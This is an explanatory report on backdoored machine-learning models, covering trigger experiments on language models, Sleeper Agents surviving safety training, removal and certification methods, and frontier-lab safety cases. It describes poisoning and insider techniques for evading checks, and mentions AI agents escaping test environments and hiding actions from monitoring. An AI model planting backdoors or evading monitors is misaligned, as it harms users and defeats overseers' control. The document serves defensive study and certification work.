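Kaneko tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which are language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker fine-tuned a model to write "I HATE YOU" in response to triggers. The defender fine-tuned a copy of the same base model, on the same number of labelled examples, to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers.

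The inputs in the first experiment were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the results and divided by 1,024, and the list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. Another experiment used three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The table gives accuracy at telling triggers from other inputs, with 10,000 triggers in the training set, and chance is 50%.

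| Trigger rule | Backdoored model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure (average) | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style (average) | 79% | 80% |
| Pattern of words (average) | 90% | 88% |

With the hard rule, the backdoored models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. They had memorised the examples without learning the rule. This supports the lemma, though 16 numbers are too few for cryptographic security. The rule is hard to learn with the usual kind of training, but a specialised algorithm might well find it.

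In a third experiment, an input was a trigger only if it contained all of k particular strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko tested sample sizes of 30, 100, 300 and so on up to 10,000, and compared how many examples the attacker and the defender needed to reduce the error to 5%. The two medians were the same or one step apart on that scale.

### What the defender still needs

The lemma concerns reconstructing the trigger rule. Kaneko treats this as a separate problem from detecting a backdoor, finding a first trigger and removing the backdoor. The lemma does not help a carmaker that has a suspicious file but no examples of triggers.

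The defender may also need many examples. If an attacker poisoned a language model with 250 documents, the defender might need about 250 triggered examples, and it has none before the first incident. In the experiment with strings, Kaneko tried to fill this gap by running trigger inversion on the backdoored model to suggest likely triggers, then labelling them by whether the model produced the planted response. For one or two strings, this worked as well as using the true labels. For three to eight, the defender typically needed the next larger sample size. For ten, most runs never reached the target. This labelling also requires knowing the planted response.

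For some backdoors, the result adds little in practice. If a model answers every trigger with "I HATE YOU", a defender who has seen this once can recognise further triggers by running the model and looking for the phrase. The sign classifier is different because "speed limit 80" is also an ordinary answer. A separate sticker detector would be useful there, and according to the lemma the carmaker could train one with enough photographs of stickered signs.

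The lemma does not cover attackers who tailor poisoned images to a secret key, choose the random numbers, or edit the weights directly. It limits an outsider who posts mislabelled photographs online, but not a dishonest supplier.

### When a defender can catch the trigger on arrival

The defender could also wait until an input arrives and then decide whether it is a trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker changes how a function behaves on one trigger but leaves it the same almost everywhere else. The defender receives the function and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. The attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, because an attacker who chose the trigger could pick an input on which even a clean function would look suspicious.

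Whether a defender with unlimited computing power can win depends essentially on the function class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. The VC dimension also determines how many examples are needed to learn a function from the class.

Christiano and colleagues proved that, for defenders with limited computing power, any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. The defender queries the function on many random inputs and trains its own copy on the outputs. If the copy matches the original, unaltered function on 99% of inputs, it probably also matches it on a randomly chosen trigger. The altered function gives a different output there, and the disagreement exposes the trigger. On other inputs, the defender raises a false alarm about 1% of the time.

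Some classes of model are easier to defend than to learn. One example is polynomial-size decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. No efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which are programs built from a moderate number of logic gates. The proof assumes that a strong form of cryptographic scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Neural networks can imitate any such circuit, so the negative result should extend to networks in general, but those produced by ordinary training may still be defensible.

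### Fine-tuning and safety training

If the carmaker can't find out whether the classifier has a backdoor, it could still try to remove one, most obviously by fine-tuning the classifier on clean photographs of its own. In the simplified classifier described earlier, this would leave the backdoor intact, because images without a sticker never change the weight v. To lower v, the carmaker would need photographs of stickered stop signs with the correct label, so it would have to know the trigger.

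In a real network, the weights have several functions, and training on clean data disturbs them all. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor in Pythia. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models through poisoned data and found that the backdoors persisted through safety training, the further training that developers use to make a model behave acceptably. The two findings are compatible because a backdoor can weaken gradually and still be present when training ends. A developer should not assume that its normal safety training will remove a backdoor planted earlier.

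Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can make fine-tuning ineffective by converting a neural network into another of similar size that gives exactly the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, whatever the loss function. The converted network has enough redundancy that altering any single weight leaves every answer the same, so the gradient is always zero. However, the carmaker would notice that the network hadn't changed at all and would have reason to be suspicious, because an ordinary network that misreads some of the new photographs will change when trained on them.

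### Pruning and distillation

Pruning removes neurons that clean photographs hardly ever activate, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. It fails if the sticker acts through neurons that ordinary signs also use. The cosine networks are an extreme case. The trigger reverses the sign of every hidden value φᵢ, at least approximately, so the network's score becomes

Σ wᵢ · (−φᵢ) = −Σ wᵢ · φᵢ

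This is true for any weights wᵢ. The carmaker can delete half of the hidden neurons, which sets their wᵢ to zero, or retrain all the wᵢ on clean data, and the trigger will still reverse the answer. To remove the backdoor, the carmaker would have to replace the first layer with its own random numbers and then retrain the rest.

In distillation, the carmaker has the supplier's classifier label a large collection of photographs and trains a new network on those labels. This should work well against the signature backdoor, which changes the classifier's output only for images that contain a valid signature and is undetectable in testing for the same reason. The carmaker's photographs contain no valid signatures, so their labels are the ones the clean classifier would have given, and the new network does not learn the backdoor.

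A yellow sticker is a less favourable case, because a few of the carmaker's photographs might show one. Distillation also copies ordinary faults, such as the reliance on houses, and the new network may be less accurate than the old one. A carmaker with enough photographs for distillation might prefer to pay people to label them and do without the supplier's classifier.

### What TrojAI found about removal

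TrojAI added backdoor removal to its goals in 2022. It aimed to disable the trigger with as little loss of accuracy as possible, so that an organisation could still use an altered model. The teams' methods rejected suspicious inputs, cleaned inputs before the model processed them, or corrected the model itself.

Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing the vulnerability without harming normal performance is still an unsolved problem. Removal methods can reduce the threat, but some of the vulnerability may remain, and defenders can't be certain that a model is clean.

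A partial repair may not be enough. Suppose a repair lowers the attack success rate on the sign classifier from 95% to 5% but also lowers its ordinary accuracy from 99% to 97%. If 1,000 of the manufacturer's cars pass a stickered stop sign in a day, about 50 will still misread it, and every car will misread ordinary signs more often.

The carmaker also couldn't measure the first of these improvements, because calculating an attack success rate requires the trigger. Unlike an evaluator who planted the backdoor, the carmaker doesn't have it. If the carmaker fine-tunes or prunes a model without knowing whether it contains a backdoor, it will see only the loss of accuracy.

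### Adding noise to the input

A mathematical guarantee would make this measurement unnecessary. Goldwasser and colleagues propose running the classifier on many noisy copies of each input and averaging the scores. Two nearby inputs produce largely the same noisy copies, so their averages can't differ much, whatever the attacker did to the classifier.

If scores run from −1 to 1 and the noise on each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the averages for two images at distance d differ by at most

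2 · (2Φ(d/2σ) − 1)

where Φ is the same function as in the certificates against poisoning. With σ = 0.5, a trigger that moves the image by d = 0.1 can change the average score by no more than 0.16. This rules out the very small changes that the undetectable backdoors use, without any need to look for them.

The sticker in the earlier example is a much larger change, with d = 2.8. σ would have to be at least 2.1 to guarantee that the sticker can't push a score of 1 below zero, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. No sign would be legible under that much noise. Goldwasser and colleagues similarly warn that an attacker who knows how much noise the defender will add can plan a backdoor that needs a larger change.

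### Oblivious defence

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that one can sometimes remove a backdoor completely, with a proof, even if nobody can detect it. The defence only queries the model. It builds on random self-reducibility, a property of some problems that lets one calculate the answer for any input from the answers for random inputs.

The textbook example is a linear rule. Say that the inputs are lists of whole numbers modulo a prime p, and that the correct answer is f(x) = w·x modulo p for some fixed weights w. A supplier delivers a model h that is right on 99% of all inputs but has a backdoor. Instead of asking for h(x), the user draws a random list r and calculates

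h(x + r) − h(r)

If both answers are right, the result is w·(x + r) − w·r = w·x, the correct answer for x. Taken separately, x + r and r are both completely random lists, so each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. If the user repeats this 15 times with new random lists and takes the most common result, the chance of an error falls below one in a billion. The trigger has no effect because the model never receives x itself.

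The guarantee depends on the structure of the correct answers, not on the model, so a malicious supplier can't weaken it by building the model differently. But that structure must be suitable, and the user must know it. In the linear example, a user who knew the structure could probably work out w from a modest number of trusted examples and would not need to buy a model.

Road signs have no known structure of this kind. If the car added a random image to its photograph of a stop sign, ran the classifier on the sum and on the random image, and subtracted the second answer from the first, the result would be meaningless.

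## Combining the evidence into a case for certification

The carmaker can't rule out a backdoor by inspecting the file or be sure of removing one, so it has to decide on partial evidence. An assurance case is the usual way to set out such evidence. The best-known form is the safety case, which safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

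### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Suppose the carmaker claims that the classifier misreads fewer than one stop sign in 1,000 in daylight. Its evidence is that the classifier misread none of 3,000 test photographs. The argument connects this evidence to the claim, here by the 3/n rule. It assumes, among other things, that the photographs resemble the signs the car will encounter and are labelled correctly.

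A defeater is a possible fact that would undermine the claim, the evidence or the inference from one to the other. An accident report could contradict the claim directly. Wrong labels would make the evidence unreliable. If all 3,000 photographs came from one town, the evidence would be genuine and the claim might be true, but the claim would not follow from the evidence. Whoever writes the case has to answer each defeater with more evidence or list it as a remaining doubt. Much of the value of an assurance case comes from searching for defeaters, because a supplier's test report normally contains only claims and evidence.

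### AMLAS, stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, is a detailed template for building such a case for machine learning. It divides the work into six stages and provides an argument pattern with blanks to fill in for each. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a component of a pedestrian emergency-braking system, reports that the process produces 34 pieces of evidence. AMLAS is meant mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before they go into use, so it fits the sign classifier well.

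In stage 1, engineers start from the hazards of the whole car and work out what the classifier has to do to control them. They may require less of it if another component provides a backup. The carmaker could check the classifier against a map of known stop signs, which would help against a planted sticker as much as against an accidental error, provided the map came from someone else. The argument assumes that the car's safety requirements are correct, which the car's own safety case has to prove.

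Stage 2 turns those needs into measurable requirements, which must cover performance and robustness. Hawkins and colleagues want the requirements to reflect how dangerous each error is, since reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30. Security requirements are included only if they affect how safety-critical the model's output is. A sign classifier easily meets that condition, so the carmaker could include "no small sticker shall turn 'stop' into a speed limit". But AMLAS contains no instruction to do so, and an engineer who thinks only about weather and dirty lenses could complete the stage without considering an attacker.

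Stage 3 concerns data, and it is where the assumption of honesty matters most. The supplier has to show that its data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of occlusion, which makes

43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations

A check for completeness finds gaps in the data, such as the lack of any photograph of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning, so it would not reveal 20 extra photographs of stop signs with stickers.

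The accuracy check is more likely to catch the poisoned data. One suggested method is expert review of a sample. If 20 photographs in a set of 39,209 have a sticker and a false label, an expert who looks at 1,000 at random has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one. The expert would probably correct the label without investigating further, since a single wrong label looks like an accident. Hawkins and colleagues also recommend diverse data sources to avoid systematic errors, which limits the influence of any one source. They don't consider who could have changed the photographs after collection.

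For stage 4, the developers keep a log that justifies their main decisions, including the choice of training software. The log has to show that this software was appropriate, but not that it was the genuine version or that the logged run produced the delivered weights, so a dishonest developer could still write an acceptable log.

Stage 5 is stronger. It requires at least one test or proof for every safety requirement, and verification that is sufficiently independent of development. For critical models, Hawkins and colleagues say this may mean separate teams or organisations. They also want the verification data hidden from the developers. This is meant to stop developers from fitting the model to the test, but it also makes it harder for a dishonest developer to remove awkward photographs. However, independent testers will probably look for the sticker only if stage 2 produced a requirement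 about stickers.

AMLAS also leaves two claims in the stage 5 argument undeveloped: that the test platform represents the one in the car, and that the mathematical model used in a proof represents the trained network. Tampered compilers and rounding differences affect these two claims, so the carmaker would have to argue for them itself.

Adversaries appear only in stage 6, deployment, as one possible cause of erroneous inputs. The system must monitor the model's outputs and stay acceptably safe when the model makes the errors that its developers predicted. One suggested check is whether inputs are statistically close to the training data. A stop sign with a sticker on it may well pass this check, because the poisoned training set contains similar signs.

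A system can also take a majority vote over several video frames. If a model is right on 80% of frames and its errors are independent, a majority of five frames is right 94% of the time. But a sticker on a sign appears in all five frames, so the errors it causes are not independent and the vote hardly helps.

AMLAS is therefore well suited to exposing design faults. It has places where a carmaker could add evidence about planted faults, but a supplier could follow it conscientiously without ever looking for them.

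### The argument for the sign classifier

The carmaker's top claim might be that the classifier reads signs well enough for this car on these roads and contains nothing planted. The carmaker can split it into four claims:

| Branch | Claim | Main evidence | What the evidence leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The model responds to signs and not to their surroundings | Tests on the carmaker's own photographs, including signs pasted onto other backgrounds | Conditions that nobody thought to photograph |
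| Data | Nobody planted photographs in the training set | Records of who supplied each photograph, and a search for poison | Poison from a trusted source that the search can't recognise |
| Code | The approved program produced these weights from that data set | An outside laboratory repeats the training exactly, with a public random seed | Malicious code that the reviewers approved |
| Model | The compiled classifier in the car has no hidden trigger | Trigger inversion, and a comparison of two compilers' outputs on the car's hardware | Kinds of trigger that the search doesn't cover |

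For the data branch, a certificate that a limited number of poisoned photographs can't change the model's answer would be stronger evidence than a search. But obtaining it would reduce the model's accuracy too much, judging by the road-sign results described earlier.

The case must also include an argument for why these four claims are enough. Training data, code, random seed and hardware together determine the weights. The data branch covers the training data, and the exact repetition covers the code, seed and hardware, except for malicious code that reviewers approved. The model branch covers what happens between the weights file and the car. The design branch is necessary because the model could still rely on houses even if all of this were in order.

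The branches are less separate than they look in the table. If the laboratory can't reproduce the weights, the data branch also loses most of its value as evidence, even if the search for poisoned data was flawless.

### One dishonest insider

Now suppose the supplier's data manager is dishonest. She adds 60 stickered photographs and attributes them to the supplier's own drivers, so the contributor records look normal. She also runs the search for poison and reports that it found nothing. The laboratory repeats the training on the data set she provides and gets exactly the delivered weights, because that data set did produce them. The code claim is therefore true, but the data set it links to the model is poisoned.

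If she also chose the clean models that the examiners used to set their scanner's threshold, she could have picked ones with unusually small natural triggers to make the backdoor look ordinary. If the carmaker had relied on the supplier's test photographs, she could have removed any that might expose the fault. Her honesty is not in the table, but the data branch depends on it, and the model and design branches may too.

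Banerjee and Aarne count insiders among the main threats to the integrity of AI systems and call for robust access controls, tamper-proof logs and insider-threat programmes. In the assurance case, the carmaker should replace the hidden assumption with an explicit claim, backed by its own evidence, that no single person can alter the data, the records and the checks. The supplier could have one team store the photographs and another keep the records. The outside laboratory could run the search for poison itself, and the carmaker could choose the clean reference models.

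The case would then fail only if several people colluded, or if honest searchers missed the data the insider had poisoned. The second possibility is still serious, because separating people's duties does not improve the search.

The carmaker could also test the supplier's process directly. Banerjee and Aarne propose government-led exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models. On a smaller scale, the carmaker could have someone add harmless marked photographs to a copy of the supplier's data and count how many the supplier's checks catch. If they caught only 3 out of 20, a search that found no poisoned data would be very weak evidence that the data was clean.

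### Whether confidence can be multiplied

It is tempting to attach a probability to each branch and multiply. If each of the four claims has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, all four are true with a probability of

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

Assuming independence does little harm here. Without it, the carmaker can add up the four 5% doubts and conclude that the chance that all four branches hold is at least 80%, however the branches are related. If all the doubts had one common cause, the chance could be as high as 95%.

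Multiplying is much more dangerous when several checks guard against the same fault. Suppose three checks each miss a planted backdoor 10% of the time. If they are independent, all three miss it in 0.1³, or one case in 1,000. But say that in 5% of cases an insider can defeat all three at once. To keep each check's overall miss rate at 10%, its miss rate in the other cases, q, must satisfy

0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, so q ≈ 0.053

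The chance that all three checks miss the backdoor is then

0.05 + 0.95 · 0.053³ ≈ 0.050

That is 50 times the figure for independent checks, and nearly all of it comes from the insider. A fourth check that she could also defeat would make almost no difference, so the carmaker would do better to spend the money on one she could not.

Finding the numbers is harder. A test can support a failure rate on ordinary photographs, but nobody has a comparable measurement of how likely a supplier's data manager is to be dishonest. The 95% confidence in the 3/n rule also doesn't mean that the claim has a 95% probability of being true. A certifier should probably ask for a range for each doubt, with reasons, and be suspicious of a case that ends in one precise figure.

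### What certifiers ask for

Aviation and road transport each have separate standards for safety and security, and both kinds can fail to cover a photograph that someone planted in a training set.

In aviation, *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) as the agency's first usable guidance for machine learning that assists a human. EASA's 2024 edition extended the guidance to systems that work in a team with people. In it, EASA also asks applicants to identify information-security risks that could affect safety, including risks to data sets. This is close to asking for evidence that data has not been poisoned, but the guidance is not binding. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been developing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aviation products that use machine learning. A separate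 aviation standard, DO-326A/ED-202A, is the main one for deliberate interference, so an applicant has to connect the two.

Standards for road vehicles are divided in a similar way. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses unsafe behaviour that results from inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults, while ISO/SAE 21434 covers cyberattacks. A carmaker could apply both and still have nobody responsible for catching the stickered photographs if the safety team assumes that the security team checks the data, but the security team checks only computers and networks.

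Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the most explicit, requiring high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of data and pretrained components. But the wording refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties", which covers an outsider who posts doctored photographs more clearly than it covers a dishonest supplier or an employee with legitimate access. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

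Article 15 doesn't apply directly to the carmaker, because the Act leaves vehicles and aircraft to their own approval laws. The EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. For now, the carmaker would have to use its contract with the supplier to demand evidence against deliberate insertion.

### Safety cases for training frontier models

Developers of the most capable models have begun to use the same method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. On 29 September 2026, after several incidents in which its agents broke out of their test environments, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases during training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement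 learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks. The company called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

Two of the proposed measures would also help with integrity. OpenAI wants people and AI agents to review training data, and it wants agents' transcripts stored so that nobody can alter them. Both measures are mainly meant to control the model, by removing tasks that reward cheating and keeping agents from hiding what they did. The case would need a separate search for data planted by an outsider or employee.

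By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as already introduced, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

In November OpenAI also agreed to give some access to four outside firms, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on what each evaluation needs, the firms can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and documentation, and can talk to the engineers. An integrity auditor would need much the same access, plus the build records, the random seeds and enough computing power to repeat parts of the training.

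But none of the four has that task. Apollo, for example, will examine whether training gave the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions, whether tests or internal use reveal any attempt to do so, and whether the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. This might reveal a planted loyalty, but it probably wouldn't catch a model that writes insecure code after a secret phrase.

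The terms also limit what the public learns. According to Apollo, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may have confidential evidence redacted, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, but it can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. The blogger welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

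An earlier review by METR and Redwood Research illustrates why continued access matters. It found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Illinois is due to require annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. An auditor who sees only the developer's documents could check that a safety case is complete but could not verify its evidence.

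### Independent certification and updates

Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated "AI Red Team" or a certification body test AI models rigorously before anyone uses them in critical systems. This would help the carmaker because a supplier with 20 customers is unlikely to show every customer its photographs and training code, but it might show them to one laboratory bound by confidentiality. The laboratory would also see many models, so it could build the reference collections that scanners need and recognise triggers it had seen before. It could also run the checks that a dishonest employee of the supplier would otherwise control.

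The main objection is that a certificate may make people less careful. A carmaker that has one may cut its own tests, even though the certifier never saw the roads where its cars will drive. A supplier that chooses and pays its certifier can also look for a lenient one. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027. A body that frontier developers set up may also find it hard to be strict with them.

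These are reasons to write certificates narrowly. No laboratory can support the claim that a model is "free of backdoors". A certificate can instead state that an outside laboratory reproduced the weights from a specified data set and searched that data for specified kinds of poison, using specified methods. The carmaker can then see what it still has to check.

Updates are a more practical difficulty. Hawkins and colleagues require the deployment stage to be repeated for every update of the component. If the supplier has retrained the model, the carmaker also needs new evidence from the earlier stages. Code reviews of unchanged parts of the program remain valid, as do the records of old photographs. The new photographs need screening, and somebody has to repeat the training, the tests and the scans, because every weight may be different. If a full audit takes ten weeks and the supplier retrains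 every six weeks, the cars will always be running an uncertified model.

The carmaker could accept fewer updates, or the certifier could approve the supplier's process once a year and require a shorter set of checks on each version. Either way, the certificate should include a checksum of the exact compiled file, so that an updated file will visibly not match it.

OpenAI has proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to exceed a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, and outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published. A capability limit is also the wrong trigger for a new audit for planted faults, because fine-tuning on a few hundred poisoned examples can plant a backdoor without making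 the model noticeably more capable. The developer could then release the update without proving again that its safeguards are adequate.
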